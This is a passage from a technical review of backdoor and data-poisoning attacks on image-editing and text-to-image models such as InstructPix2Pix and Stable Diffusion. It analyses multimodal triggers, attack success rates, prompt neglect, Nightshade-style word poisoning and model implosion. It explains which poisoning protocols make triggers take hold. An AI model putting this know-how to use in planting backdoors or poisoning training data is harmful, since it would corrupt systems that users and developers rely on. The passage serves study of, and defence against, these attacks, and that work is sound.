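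Together the two triggers raise the score by 0.96. Wang and colleagues divide that total between them using the Shapley value, which, as Hart (2008), in *Shapley Value*, recounts, Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 and which became a central idea in cooperative game theory. Its original purpose was to work out how much each player contributes to a game that several people play together. Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal (2019), in *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index*, describe the procedure: add the players one at a time in a random order, record how much each one changes the result on joining, and average over all the orders. No other method satisfies four conditions at once:

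- The shares add up to the total.
- Players with identical effects get identical shares.
- A player who never changes anything gets nothing.
- If two games are added together, each player's shares add too.

Two triggers can be added in only two orders. The image trigger's share, which Wang and colleagues call its Trigger Modality Attribution, is therefore the average of its effect alone and its effect when the text trigger is already present.

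$$\phi_I=\tfrac12\left[v(I)-v(\varnothing)\right]+\tfrac12\left[v(I,T)-v(T)\right]$$

In the example, that is half of 0.05 plus half of 0.01, or 0.03. The same calculation for text gives half of 0.95 plus half of 0.91, or 0.93. The two shares add up to 0.96, as they should.

The second measure is Cross-Trigger Interaction. It compares the effect of both triggers with the sum of their separate effects:

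$$\mathcal{I}=v(I,T)-v(I)-v(T)+v(\varnothing)$$

In the example, this is 0.46 + 0.45 − 0.45 − 0.50 = −0.04. Attribution alone cannot identify which input activates a backdoor, because very different backdoors can have the same attributions. The next table shows three idealised models, rescaled so that a normal output scores 0 and the attacker's target scores 1.

| What activates the backdoor | $v$: none, image, text, both | Image attribution | Text attribution | Interaction |
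|---|---|---|---|---|
| The text trigger | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Either trigger | 0, 1, 1, 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
| Only both together | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | +1 |

A complete collapse onto text gives an interaction of zero. A strongly negative interaction is what two fully working triggers would produce.

The two measures also contain more information than they show at first sight. Attribution is the average of the image trigger's effect alone and its effect on top of the text trigger, and interaction is the second of those minus the first. So anyone who has both measures can recover both effects:

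$$\text{effect alone}=\phi_I-\tfrac12\mathcal{I}\qquad\qquad\text{effect on top of text}=\phi_I+\tfrac12\mathcal{I}$$

In the example, 0.03 + 0.02 gives back the 0.05, and 0.03 − 0.02 gives back the 0.01. The formulas also hold for averages over many photographs, and Wang and colleagues report averages.

### The results

The attributions and interactions below are Wang and colleagues' averages over the validation set. The last two columns, which are not in their paper, come from applying the two formulas above to those averages.

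| Trigger pair | Protocol and rate | Image attribution | Text attribution | Interaction | Image trigger alone | Image trigger on top of text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White box | OR 1% | 0.0094 | 0.9550 | −0.0192 | 0.019 | 0.000 |
| | OR 5% | 0.0060 | 0.9743 | −0.0089 | 0.010 | 0.002 |
| | OR 10% | 0.0340 | 0.8869 | −0.0668 | 0.067 | 0.001 |
| | AND 1% | 0.0052 | 0.9371 | −0.0056 | 0.008 | 0.002 |
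| | AND 5% | 0.0045 | 0.9532 | −0.0086 | 0.009 | 0.000 |
| | AND 10% | 0.0040 | 0.9747 | −0.0102 | 0.009 | −0.001 |
| Eyeglasses | OR 1% | 0.1107 | 0.8329 | −0.2014 | 0.211 | 0.010 |
| | OR 5% | 0.1200 | 0.7376 | −0.2174 | 0.229 | 0.011 |
| | OR 10% | 0.1404 | 0.7469 | −0.1459 | 0.213 | 0.067 |
| | AND 1% | 0.0932 | 0.8533 | −0.1824 | 0.184 | 0.002 |
| | AND 5% | 0.1063 | 0.8907 | −0.2185 | 0.216 | −0.003 |
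| | AND 10% | 0.1065 | 0.8947 | −0.2149 | 0.214 | −0.001 |
| Stop sign | OR 1% | 0.0041 | 0.9687 | −0.0114 | 0.010 | −0.002 |
| | OR 5% | 0.0043 | 0.9280 | −0.0094 | 0.009 | 0.000 |
| | OR 10% | 0.0053 | 0.9580 | −0.0109 | 0.011 | 0.000 |
| | AND 1% | 0.0045 | 0.9830 | −0.0093 | 0.009 | 0.000 |
| | AND 5% | 0.0048 | 1.0033 | −0.0101 | 0.010 | 0.000 |
| | AND 10% | 0.0045 | 1.0036 | −0.0099 | 0.009 | 0.000 |

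Text had a higher attribution than the image in all 18 models, regardless of the protocol or poisoning rate. Its attribution ranged from about 0.74 to 1.00, against 0.004 to 0.14 for the image. The two attributions add up to the total rise in the score rather than to 1. That total depends on the CLIP similarity between the target and the faces, so the text attribution can be slightly above 1. Text accounts for at least 96% of the total with the white box or the stop sign and for 84% to 90% with the eyeglasses.

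### Interference or a ceiling

The interaction is negative in every row. Wang and colleagues interpret this as "redundancy/interference" between the triggers and call their coordination "slightly counterproductive". The numbers are consistent with redundancy but mostly not with interference.

If the image trigger interfered with the text trigger, adding it would weaken the attack and make the last column clearly negative. The column is negative in ten rows, but never below −0.003. In 17 of the 18 rows it is close to zero, between −0.003 and 0.011.

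The interaction is negative because it subtracts the image trigger's effect alone, which is small, from its effect when the text trigger is also present, which is roughly zero because the output is already the attacker's picture. If the effect with the text trigger were exactly zero, the interaction would be exactly minus twice the image attribution. The values in the table are close to this. For the eyeglasses under AND poisoning at 5%, the predicted interaction is −0.213 and the measured one is −0.219.

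Wang and colleagues' example images also support this. In one, the eyeglasses activated the backdoor on their own, but the word "anonymous" also activated it on the same photograph. They describe the image trigger's successes as a subset of the text trigger's, which means the image trigger's success rate cannot exceed the text trigger's.

A more negative interaction is also not a sign of worse interference. If two triggers worked independently, one on 78% of photographs and the other on 99.6%, together they would work on 99.9%. The interaction, calculated on success rates, would be about −0.78, far below any value in the table, even though neither trigger interferes with the other. The eyeglasses have the most negative interactions because they have the strongest effect of the three image triggers.

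The exception to this pattern is the eyeglasses under OR poisoning at 10%, where the image trigger added about 0.07 to the effect of the text trigger. By the same arithmetic, the text trigger alone had an effect of 0.82 in that model, compared with 1.00 under AND poisoning at 10%, so the image trigger had room to add to it. But the text trigger was nearly as weak under OR poisoning at 5% (0.85), and there the image trigger added only 0.01. Wang and colleagues report one figure per setting, with no repeated training runs, so the exception could be chance.

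The image trigger's effect on its own, rather than its attribution, is the right measure for deciding whether to screen uploaded photographs, because an attacker who can alter only the photograph gets only that effect. For the eyeglasses, it was 0.18 to 0.23, roughly a fifth to a quarter of the effect of both triggers together. The attribution is about half as large because it averages this effect with one that is close to zero.

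Even the effect alone may be partly an artefact of the scoring. The models had learned to return the face they were given, so if that face has glasses pasted onto it, the output probably has them too. The glasses make the output less similar to the clean reference whether or not a cat appears. Success rates for the image trigger alone in these 18 models would show how much of the 0.2 comes from the backdoor, but the paper does not give them.

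### Whether the image triggers work at all

Wang and colleagues trained further models with one trigger at a time to check whether the image triggers were simply ineffective, which would explain the whole result.

| Image trigger | Success, trained alone | False activations on clean inputs | Success of the paired text trigger, trained alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| White box | 0.776 | 0.018 | 0.996 |
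| Eyeglasses | 0.609 | 0.036 | 0.996 |
| Stop sign | 0.698 | 0.001 | 0.996 |

So the image triggers do work, though less reliably than the words. The paper doesn't report the poisoning rate for these models or the criterion for success, so we can't compare them precisely with the jointly trained models. The difference is still very large. When the stop sign was the only trigger in training, it activated the backdoor on about 70% of photographs. In models also trained with "latte coffee", the stop sign alone had an effect of about 0.01, out of a maximum of about 1.

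How well an image trigger works alone doesn't predict how well it keeps its influence in joint training, at least among these three. The eyeglasses were the weakest when trained alone but kept the most influence when trained with a word. They also had the most false activations, perhaps because some people in CelebA already wear glasses.

A text trigger is also not always stronger than an image trigger, although this was true of the triggers that Wang and colleagues chose. In *TrojanEdit*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2024) applied nine existing single-trigger attacks to InstructPix2Pix, with a fixed picture as the target. The five attacks with the trigger in the image succeeded on 52% to 75% of inputs. Three of the four with the trigger in the text succeeded on 90% to 94%, but the fourth, by Zhai and colleagues, succeeded on only 30%.

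### What each protocol can show

The nine AND models show which rule a model learns when the training data fit more than one, so they are weak evidence that it cannot learn a joint rule. In AND training, every poisoned example has both triggers and every clean example has neither, so the rules "this word means cat" and "this word and this patch together mean cat" both fit the data perfectly. No example pairs a single trigger with a normal output, so training does not penalise the model for learning the simpler rule.

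Earlier work on models that answer questions about pictures supports this. In *Dual-Key Multimodal Backdoors for Visual Question Answering*, Walmer, Sikka and colleagues (2021) found that when every poisoned example had both triggers, the models generally learned to respond to only one, usually the one in the question. Adding examples with a single trigger and the correct answer changed the behaviour. With a plain coloured patch as the image trigger, the attack then succeeded 78.5% of the time with both triggers, 22.7% with the question trigger alone, and less than 0.3% with the patch alone.

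With those success rates, and assuming a rate of zero when there is no trigger, Wang and colleagues' formulas give attributions of about 0.28 for the image and 0.51 for the text, and an interaction of about +0.56. So the measures can detect triggers that depend on each other. None of the 18 editing models had been trained in a way that encouraged this dependence.

Guo and colleagues found a collapse on other data, which they call backdoor modality bias. They fine-tuned InstructPix2Pix on part of LAION-400M, a large set of captioned images from the web, using poisoned examples with both triggers. The text trigger alone succeeded 96.45% of the time, the image trigger alone 0%, and the two together 96.35%. According to the paper's abstract, the visual trigger usually dominates, but the paper's text and results show the reverse. Finding the collapse on this data makes it less likely to be specific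 to face photographs. The experiment has the same weakness as AND poisoning, though, because the data never contradicted a rule based on the text alone.

OR poisoning is the better test, because a model that responds only to the word gets a third of its poisoned training examples wrong, the ones with just the image trigger. A model that had learned everything in the data would respond to either trigger, and the interaction would be near −1. Instead, the effect of the image trigger alone was 0.01 to 0.07 for the white box and the stop sign, and a little over 0.2 for the eyeglasses. The models therefore failed to learn something that the training rewarded. Wang and colleagues suggest that text gives a stronger training signal and that fine image detail gets lost when the model combines its inputs, but they test neither idea.

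### The copying task and the guidance scale

Two features of the set-up could have favoured the text trigger, and the experiments rule out neither.

One is the clean task, which only required the model to copy clean photographs, so their captions were useless to it. The trigger word was the only text in the training set that changed the correct output. The picture, however, mattered in every clean example, and a pasted white box was one more detail to copy unless the model learned to treat it differently. In real editing data, such as the examples Brooks and colleagues used to train the original InstructPix2Pix, the instruction determines what has to change. A trigger word there would be one of thousands of phrases that affect the picture, which might weaken its advantage over an image trigger or might make no difference. An OR experiment on real edits would show which.

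The copying task would also hide prompt neglect, because a model that returned every clean photograph unchanged, whatever the prompt, would have appeared to work normally.

The other feature is guidance, which has separate scales for the picture ($s_I$) and the text ($s_T$). In one comparison, Brooks and colleagues fixed $s_T$ at 7.5 and varied $s_I$ between 1.0 and 2.2. Suppose that each trigger in a backdoored model, used alone, shifts the denoiser's prediction part of the way towards the cat, by the same amount. The word's shift appears in the text term, so guidance multiplies it by 7.5. If the patch works regardless of the caption, its shift appears in the picture term and is multiplied by 2.2 at most. The word would then push the image towards the cat at least three times as hard, even though the model had learned both triggers equally well.

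Wang and colleagues do not report their guidance scales, so we can't tell how much of the gap arises during generation. Guidance doesn't seem to explain all of it, since the patches worked fairly well in the models trained on one trigger, presumably at the same settings. Repeating the four runs with both scales set to 1 would remove the difference, because the formula then reduces to the denoiser's plain prediction with both inputs.

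It is also unclear how far the result extends beyond InstructPix2Pix, where the photograph and the text enter the network by different routes. Guo and colleagues attacked four editing models, but they also compared the triggers after plain joint training only on InstructPix2Pix. Newer designs that put text and image tokens into one sequence might rely on two triggers in different proportions.

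## How backdoor and poisoning training weakens the prompt

In Wang and colleagues' backdoored models, a planted trigger word made the model return the attacker's picture whatever the user had uploaded. If a trigger is always paired with one target picture in training, the model minimises its loss by ignoring the rest of the prompt whenever the trigger appears. Poorer handling of prompts without the trigger needs another explanation, because the training loss doesn't reward it.

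### When ignoring the prompt minimises the loss

In training, the denoiser receives a mix of the picture's latent $z$ and noise $\epsilon$:

$$z_t=\alpha_t z+\sigma_t\epsilon$$

Here $\alpha_t$ and $\sigma_t$ set the amounts of each at timestep $t$. Suppose every training example with the trigger has the same target picture, whose latent is $z^*$. Then $z$ can only be $z^*$, and rearranging the equation gives the noise exactly:

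$$\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,\tau(y))=\frac{z_t-\alpha_t z^*}{\sigma_t}$$

This prediction has zero error, and the prompt $y$ doesn't appear on the right-hand side. Once the trigger is present, no other word can improve the prediction.

To see how training removes the influence of the other words, suppose the latent is a single number, with $z^*=2$, $\alpha_t=0.6$ and $\sigma_t=0.8$. If $z_t$ is 2.0, the noise must be $(2.0-1.2)/0.8=1.0$, whether the caption mentions a beach or a forest. If a denoiser predicts 1.1 for the beach and 0.9 for the forest, its squared error is 0.01 on each. Training reduces that error by moving both predictions toward the same value, 1.0.

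A higher guidance scale cannot restore the prompt's influence, because the model makes the same prediction for any two prompts that contain the trigger. The guidance gap can still be large, as in the earlier beach example, so a tester has to compare two triggered prompts to detect that the model is ignoring the rest of the prompt. In an editing model, the source photograph also drops out of the formula.

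The argument also applies to models that don't predict noise. Stable Diffusion 3 and similar models predict the difference between noise and picture, and under the trigger the best prediction also depends only on $z_t$, $t$ and $z^*$. A model that generates images token by token would, under the trigger, give all its probability to the target's tokens.

The target can also be a set of pictures. Suppose the trigger is paired with a thousand different cat pictures, chosen independently of the caption. The best prediction then replaces $z^*$ with the average of those pictures, each weighted by its probability given $z_t$. Different seeds would give different cats, but the rest of the prompt would still have no effect.

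### Targets that leave the prompt something to do

The prompt keeps its use if the target varies with it. Take a backdoor that adds a small patch to whatever picture the user asked for. Let $x$ be the picture without the patch, $p$ the patch, and $m$ a mask equal to 1 where the patch goes and 0 elsewhere. The training picture is $(1-m)x+mp$, and the best prediction is

$$\epsilon_\theta=\frac{z_t-\alpha_t\left[(1-m)\,\mathbb{E}[x\mid z_t,y]+mp\right]}{\sigma_t}$$

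The term $\mathbb{E}[x\mid z_t,y]$ is the average picture consistent with the noisy latent and the prompt. Inside the patch the prompt has no influence, and outside it the prompt matters as much as before. (This is approximate for latents, because the encoder blends neighbouring pixels.)

An object swap removes the influence of one word. If the trigger turns dogs into cats, the model's best output for "a dog sits in an umbrella" is what a clean model would produce for "a cat sits in an umbrella", so the model still has to use the word "umbrella". A style backdoor overrides any other style the user asks for, but the model still uses the subject of the prompt. None of the backdoors that Zhai and colleagues built encourages the model to ignore the whole prompt, but the fixed picture that Wang and colleagues used does.

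Even with a fixed target, training does not reward a model for ignoring prompts that lack the trigger. The clean and poisoned examples have different inputs, so a network with unlimited capacity could learn to produce the target for triggered prompts without changing its other predictions.

Even in that case, if some of the examples with blanked prompts are poisoned, the target becomes part of what the model draws when the prompt is empty, and guidance would then push ordinary pictures slightly away from the target. A more serious problem is that a real network handles triggered and ordinary prompts with the same weights.

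### Damage to prompts near the target

In *When Backdoors Go Beyond Triggers*, Chen and Zhu (2026) measured what happens to ordinary prompts when an attack changes the text encoder. They used a version of the Rickrolling attack that fine-tunes only the encoder of Stable Diffusion 1.4. The trigger made the model add a style, such as black and white, or an object, such as a dog.

The black-and-white backdoor damaged the model's ability to produce black-and-white images without the trigger. The backdoored model generated a cat in colour from the trigger-free prompt "a black and white photo of a cat".

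To measure the damage inside the encoder, Chen and Zhu compare the vectors that the clean and backdoored encoders produce for the same prompt $x$. Their semantic drift score is

$$\text{SDS}(x)=1-\cos\left(f_{\text{clean}}(x),f_{\text{bd}}(x)\right)$$

Drift equals zero if the backdoor hasn't changed the direction of the vector. The tests of the style backdoors used 120 prompts that mentioned the target style in some form and 120 controls with neutral words such as "photo". The dog backdoor had its own set of dog prompts. The average drift for the related prompts was 9.43 times that of the controls for black and white, 3.17 times for blur and 1.50 times for the dog backdoor.

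Their second measure is the change in CLIP score between the two models' images for the same prompt and seed, measured with an unmodified CLIP. For the black-and-white backdoor, changes stayed near zero for the control prompts, but the score fell by 0.10, about a third of a normal score, for the worst-affected related prompts. The difference between the two groups was statistically significant ($t=-3.61$) and amounts to about half a standard deviation if each prompt contributed one value.

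The dog backdoor showed no significant difference between related prompts and controls ($t=0.21$, $p=0.83$). Chen and Zhu's figures don't support their argument that the worst-affected dog prompts still suffered severely. The score at the 5th percentile was −0.026 for related prompts and −0.023 for controls, and at the 1st percentile the controls did slightly worse.

Their explanation starts from two conflicting demands on the encoder. The attack pulls triggered prompts towards the target's vector, while another part of the training loss holds clean prompts in place. The target itself should move little, and the prompts around it should move more. Let $h(x)$ be the shift in the vector of prompt $x$, and $x_0$ the target. For a nearby prompt, a small step $\delta$ away, the shift is roughly

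$$h(x_0+\delta)\approx h(x_0)+J\delta$$

where the matrix $J$ describes how quickly the shift changes with distance from the target. Chen and Zhu estimated its effect by making small changes to prompts, such as replacing "grayscale photo" with "monochrome photo". Near the target style, such changes altered the shift more than they did for the controls, and the two main directions accounted for more of the variation. This is what they mean by calling the distortion low-rank: a few directions dominate, so related prompts move together instead of scattering.

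The low-rank account explains why a whole family of prompts fails together, but not why prompts for black-and-white pictures lose that style even though the attack pulls triggered prompts towards it.

A comparison with another attack supports the idea that changing shared weights causes the damage. When the attacker learned a vector for one new token and left the encoder frozen, the CLIP changes for black-and-white prompts largely overlapped with those for the controls, and only a few prompts did noticeably worse.

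These results show distortion rather than prompt neglect, since the cat still appears and unrelated prompts work almost normally. Chen and Zhu did not test backdoors in the denoiser, such as those of Zhai and colleagues, but their results do show why an average over general prompts can hide the failure of a whole style. Earlier work on the same attack reported an average CLIP score of about 0.28, against 0.30 for the clean model. A tester who doesn't know the target would have to break the scores down by style and subject to see the failure.

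### When the target appears without its trigger

Poisoned training can also make the attacker's target appear in response to ordinary prompts. Braun, Grebe and colleagues (2026), in *Token by Token, Compromised*, studied LIQUID and Janus-Pro, two unified models that generate both text and pictures token by token. Their attack trains a model to draw a chosen symbol or scene in response to a trigger word, and then to write a chosen text in response to that picture.

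One experiment used a rainbow flag as the target and varied how the poisoned training linked the text to the picture. The text appeared only with pictures that contained the flag in the specific version, and with arbitrary pictures in the loose version. The experiment tested both versions with poisoned training data and with an attack that controls the training process.

| Model and attack | Target on clean prompts, specific link | Target on clean prompts, loose link | Success in both picture and text, specific link | Success in both picture and text, loose link |
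|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIQUID, poisoned data | 0% | 11.0% | 48.4% | 36.2% |
| Janus-Pro, poisoned data | 0% | 13.3% | 90.3% | 58.8% |
| LIQUID, controlled training | 0% | 4.0% | 57.8% | 10.2% |
| Janus-Pro, controlled training | 0% | 20.9% | 35.0% | 42.1% |

With the loose link, the target appeared on 4% to 21% of prompts that did not contain the trigger. Braun and colleagues call this a general bias towards the target. Unlike the drift in the text encoder, this bias may not need shared weights to explain it. As written, their loss for the loose link trains the model to produce the text after any picture, without requiring the trigger. A model that learned its data well would therefore sometimes produce the text on clean prompts.

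A third version tied the text directly to the trigger word and left out the picture. The target then never appeared on clean prompts, but the attack succeeded in both outputs only 5% to 23% of the time. So the leak came from an imprecise link and did not occur with this weak but specific one, though the comparison covers only one target.

Leaks were rarer in the attacks that changed only pictures. Across 24 combinations of model, attack, trigger and target, the target appeared on at most 3.2% of clean prompts. An unwanted flag doesn't show that the model ignored the prompt, since the rest of the picture may be what the user asked for. Braun and colleagues checked the quality of clean pictures with FID, which doesn't take the prompt into account and so can't show whether the model ignored it.

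Braun and colleagues did find other damage in LIQUID. On POPE, a benchmark of questions about which objects a picture contains, it scored 77.3 after fine-tuning on clean data and 72.4 to 74.8 after fine-tuning on data poisoned for the picture-only attack. Janus-Pro's score did not fall. They suggest the difference arises because LIQUID uses the same decoder for text and pictures, while Janus-Pro separates generating pictures from understanding them.

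### Changing what a word means

Poisoning can corrupt a model's response to ordinary prompts, without any trigger. *Nightshade* (Shan, Ding and colleagues, 2023) attacked everyday words, so that a model asked for a dog would draw a cat for every user. Although the models had trained on hundreds of millions of pictures, the attack needed only about a hundred poisoned ones per word, because any one word accounts for a tiny share of the training data.

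The damage from poisoning spread to related words. Shan and colleagues measured the distance between words in the text encoder's space and used a CLIP classifier to count how often Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL) failed to draw the requested concept. Clean models failed less than 8% of the time.

| Distance from the poisoned concept | Failures with 100 poisoned examples | Failures with 300 poisoned examples |
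|---|---|---|
| The concept itself | 85% | 97% |
| Up to 3 | 76% | 96% |
| 3 to 6 | 69% | 88% |
| 6 to 9 | 22% | 55% |
| More than 9 | 5% | 6% |

Words such as "puppy" and "husky" failed along with "dog", while distant words worked normally.

In the poisoned examples, the picture depended almost entirely on the poisoned word, so training on them did little to make the model use the rest of the caption. If the model had learned from those examples alone, then by the earlier derivation any prompt containing "dog" would give a cat and nothing else. In practice, the model still combined words. When Shan and colleagues tied "dog" to cats and "fantasy art" to impressionism in one model, a prompt containing both gave a cat in an impressionist-like style. The clean examples far outnumbered the poisoned ones and presumably kept the model using the other words.

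With one or two poisoned words, the model misreads those words but still uses its prompt. The attack also worked on longer prompts such as "a blue dog", with success rates of 89% to 91%. The classifier checked only which animal appeared, so those rates don't show whether the animal was blue.

Chen and Zhu reproduced the single-word attack on a small scale, with 100 mislabelled pictures of pets. They found that poisoning "dog" to produce cats also made the model worse at prompts that asked for cats. This supports the finding that damage spreads to nearby concepts, but the replication is loose. Chen and Zhu measured drift in the text encoder, so their training must have changed it, whereas later work from the Nightshade group describes the encoder as fixed.

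### Poisoning hundreds of words at once

Shan and colleagues then poisoned many unrelated words in the same model, with 100 examples for each. SDXL's average CLIP score fell from 0.33 to 0.27 with 100 words poisoned, 0.24 with 250 and 0.21 with 500. Pictures of random noise scored 0.20. Even prompts without any poisoned words, such as "a person" or "a painting", produced badly degraded pictures.

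Ding, Li and colleagues (2024), from the same University of Chicago group, called this failure model implosion in *Understanding Implosion in Text-to-Image Generative Models* and tested it on more models. In the main experiment, they fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 on 50,000 captioned pictures, with 40 poisoned examples for each affected word. They trained some models on openly mislabelled pictures and others on pictures that still looked right to people but had been altered to resemble another object to the model's encoder.

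A picture counted as matching its prompt if its CLIP score was above 0.236, a threshold that about 90% of the clean model's pictures passed. Each picture also had a separate score for how attractive it was. The table covers words that were not poisoned.

| Words poisoned | Poisoned share of training data | Matching pictures, mislabelled data | Matching pictures, altered data | Attractive pictures, mislabelled data |
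|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 90% | 90% | 91% |
| 100 | 8% | 66% | 72% | 85% |
| 250 | 20% | 44% | 63% | 82% |
| 500 | 40% | 34% | 55% | 76% |

Ding and colleagues describe the output of an imploded model as random and incoherent, but many of the pictures apparently looked fine and just didn't match the prompt, as would be expected from prompt neglect. Based on the shares they report, 41% of pictures across all the words they tested were attractive but didn't match the prompt when 500 words were poisoned through mislabelled data, compared with 2% for the clean model.

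They don't prove that a model ignores its prompt, though, because a model that draws a different wrong object for each prompt is still using the prompt. Neither Shan and colleagues nor Ding and colleagues measured whether pictures from different prompts differed more than pictures from the same prompt, which would have distinguished the two cases.

The match threshold is also unreliable. In a test that poisoned 500 words in Stable Diffusion 2.1, 72% of the pictures still counted as matching, but only 29% counted as attractive, and many were a single block of colour. Some of those blocks probably counted as matches, though they could all have been among the 28% that did not.

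The attention maps come closest to showing that the model ignores its prompt. In a healthy model, the map for "dog" highlights the dog in the picture. In the imploded models, most maps looked like scattered noise. For prompts with two objects, such as a dog wearing a hat, the maps for the two words were also very similar. Ding and colleagues conclude that cross-attention no longer distinguishes between the words.

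The maps don't fully support that conclusion, because they show only the attention weights, not the values that the weights multiply. If every patch gave "dog" and "hat" equal weight, the model would lose information about where each object belongs, but a prompt about a car would still give it different values. Similar maps could therefore come from a model that mixes up its prompt or from one that ignores it.

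### Why many poisoned words might break a model

To explain implosion, Ding and colleagues treat training as matching a map of captions to a map of pictures. They measure how hard this is with a quantity called alignment difficulty. For $N$ training pairs of pictures $x_i$ and captions $y_i$, it is

$$AD=\frac{a}{N}\sum_i D(x_i,y_i)+\frac{1-a}{N^2}\sum_{i,k}\left|D_{\text{img}}(x_i,x_k)-D_{\text{txt}}(y_i,y_k)\right|$$

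The first part is the average distance between a picture and its own caption. The second is larger when similar captions go with dissimilar pictures, or the reverse. Ding and colleagues set the weight $a$ to 0.8 and measure the distances with CLIP.

They prove that, if different concepts are well separated, some way of poisoning the data makes the difficulty grow with the number of poisoned words. They conjecture that this difficulty leads to implosion because, beyond some level, the network can't learn all the conflicting associations, so it blends them into an average that corresponds to no real picture. This explanation depends on the network's limited capacity, since a perfect denoiser trained on conflicting examples of "dog" would sometimes draw a dog and sometimes a cat, not a blend.

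In the experiments, difficulty rose and performance fell as the number of poisoned words increased, but difficulty doesn't predict performance across the two kinds of poisoning. With mislabelled data for 100 words, difficulty was 0.470 and 65% of all pictures matched their prompts. With altered data for 500 words, difficulty was slightly lower, at 0.465, but only 57% matched.

In the main experiments, the number of poisoned words and the amount of poisoned data also rose together, so their effects can't be separated. A test on CIFAR10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, suggests that the amount alone isn't enough to make a model implode. With eight classes poisoned, about a third of the training pairs were wrong, but the model still drew the other two classes correctly 87% of the time. However, accuracy on unpoisoned classes varied a lot, and was only 62% with two classes poisoned. Ding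 and colleagues conclude that this model did not implode, probably because ten labels are few enough to learn even when some are contradictory.

This differs from how the fixed-picture backdoor weakens the prompt. A backdoored model ignores the prompt after a trigger because it learned to do so from its training data. With 500 words poisoned, 60% of the training captions were still correct, so a model that used them would predict the noise better than one that ignored them. If an imploded model does neglect its prompt, it has therefore failed to learn something useful.

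Further training on clean data repaired only part of the damage. Ding and colleagues started with a model in which altered pictures had poisoned 500 words, cutting the share of pictures that matched their prompts from 90% to 57%. Training on another 10,000 clean examples raised the share to 70%, but 30,000 raised it only to 73%. They recommend going back to a copy of the model saved before the poisoning.

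## Why one input wins over another during training

When Wang and colleagues trained models on a trigger word and a trigger patch, the models learned the word and largely missed the patch. The researchers suggest that text produces stronger gradients and that text and image features are poorly aligned, but they measured neither. Research on other multimodal models suggests that inputs compete for shared neurons. The experiment's design may also be a cause, since the text served no other purpose in the clean examples. Several of these explanations could be true at once, but they lead to different predictions.

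### Unequal gradients

The gradient of the loss shows, for each weight, which change would lower the loss fastest. If one input produces larger gradients, the model learns to use that input first, and little error remains to drive learning from the other.

Suppose a model must output 1 for every poisoned example, and each example contains both triggers, a word with signal strength 1 and a patch with signal strength 0.3. The output is $1\cdot w_T+0.3\cdot w_I$, and both weights start at zero. Each training step raises each weight by half the remaining error times its signal strength.

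| Step | Word's contribution | Patch's contribution | Remaining error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.045 | 0.455 |
| 2 | 0.728 | 0.065 | 0.207 |
| 3 | 0.831 | 0.075 | 0.094 |
| End | 0.917 | 0.083 | 0 |

The patch and the word both predict the target perfectly, but the patch ends up with 8% of the effect. If each were trained alone, the patch would take about 100 steps to bring the error down to 0.01, while the word would take 7. This matches the result under AND poisoning, where the patches worked alone but not alongside a word.

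OR poisoning is harder to explain by unequal gradients. After the model had learned the word, the patch-only examples would still have an error of 0.917, so they would keep raising the patch's weight. In this toy model, the word and the patch end up contributing equally. Unequal gradients should therefore only delay learning of the patch under OR poisoning, and more training on patch-only examples should shorten that delay.

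Wang and colleagues' results show little sign of that. Based on their batch size and number of steps, the models were trained on about five times as many patch-only examples at a poisoning rate of 10% as at 1%. The effect of the image trigger alone barely changed for the stop sign and the eyeglasses, and increased only for the white box, from 0.019 to 0.067. Either the delay is much longer than these runs, or something else limits the patch's effect.

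A model may not learn the most useful input first. *Balancing Multi-modal Sensor Learning via Multi-objective Optimization* (2025) gives a toy example in which the model learns one input first even though learning the other lowers the loss more.

### Small leads that grow

In the toy model, each weight grows at a rate set by its signal. In a network with several layers, growth can also depend on how much the network has already learned, so one input's small lead widens. *Modality Competition* (Huang, Lin and colleagues, 2022) proves that this can make a classifier learn from one input and learn almost nothing from the other.

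Their network has a one-layer encoder for each of two inputs and adds the encoders' outputs together. Let $\Gamma$ measure how well an encoder's best neuron matches the feature it needs to detect. Early in training, with learning rate $\eta$ and a roughly constant factor $A$,

$$\Gamma_{t+1}\approx\Gamma_t+\eta A\,\Gamma_t^{\,q-1}\qquad(q\geq 3)$$

Suppose $q=3$, the values of $A$ are equal, and one encoder starts at 0.011 and the other at 0.010. When the first reaches 1, the second has reached only about 0.1, so a 10% lead has become a tenfold one. The loss then falls, and the lagging encoder stays near its starting point until training is almost over.

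Huang and colleagues assume that each input is sometimes too weak to identify the class, with probability $\mu_1$ for one input and $\mu_2$ for the other. A network trained on one input alone misclassifies roughly that share of new examples. A network trained on both has an error rate of about $p_1\mu_1+p_2\mu_2$, where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the probabilities that the first and second inputs win. If the inputs are too weak in 2% and 10% of examples, and the better one wins 70% of the time, joint training gives an error rate of about 4.4%, compared with about 2% for the better input alone.

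The theorem describes a less complete collapse than the paper's wording suggests. With $K$ classes, it guarantees that a losing encoder, tested alone, has an error of at least $1/K$, which Huang and colleagues call almost random guessing. But random guessing gives an error of $1-1/K$, and an error of $1/K$ is closer to failing on one class. The winning encoder in the proof can also differ between classes, so a model could rely on text for some classes and on images for others.

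In an experiment on classifying items from text and pictures, how much the model learned from the pictures varied by class. When researchers tested the jointly trained model's image encoder alone, its accuracy was zero on some classes, such as "fabric" and "business", that a model trained only on images had partly learned.

Other experiments suggest that early training matters. *Critical Learning Periods for Multisensory Integration in Deep Networks* (2022) found that it affected how well a network combined stereo and multiview images, even though these sources are alike and equally informative. *Shaping Initial State Prevents Modality Competition in Multi-modal Fusion* (2025) trained audio and visual encoders separately for different lengths of time before joining them. The length of this separate training strongly affected how much each input contributed at the start of joint training.

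Training order also matters in much larger models. *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* (2026) trained a model on text alone before introducing images. The longer the text-only phase lasted, the less active the model's visual layers became and the less it attended to image patches.

InstructPix2Pix has a similar history. Its text pathway comes from Stable Diffusion, while the channels for the source photograph started at zero and were trained later. That could have given the trigger word an advantage, although the photograph channels had also had a full round of training before Wang and colleagues added any triggers. Their 18 models all started from the same pretrained network, and text won every time. Random variation in the added weights alone probably doesn't explain this result.

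### Conflicting gradients

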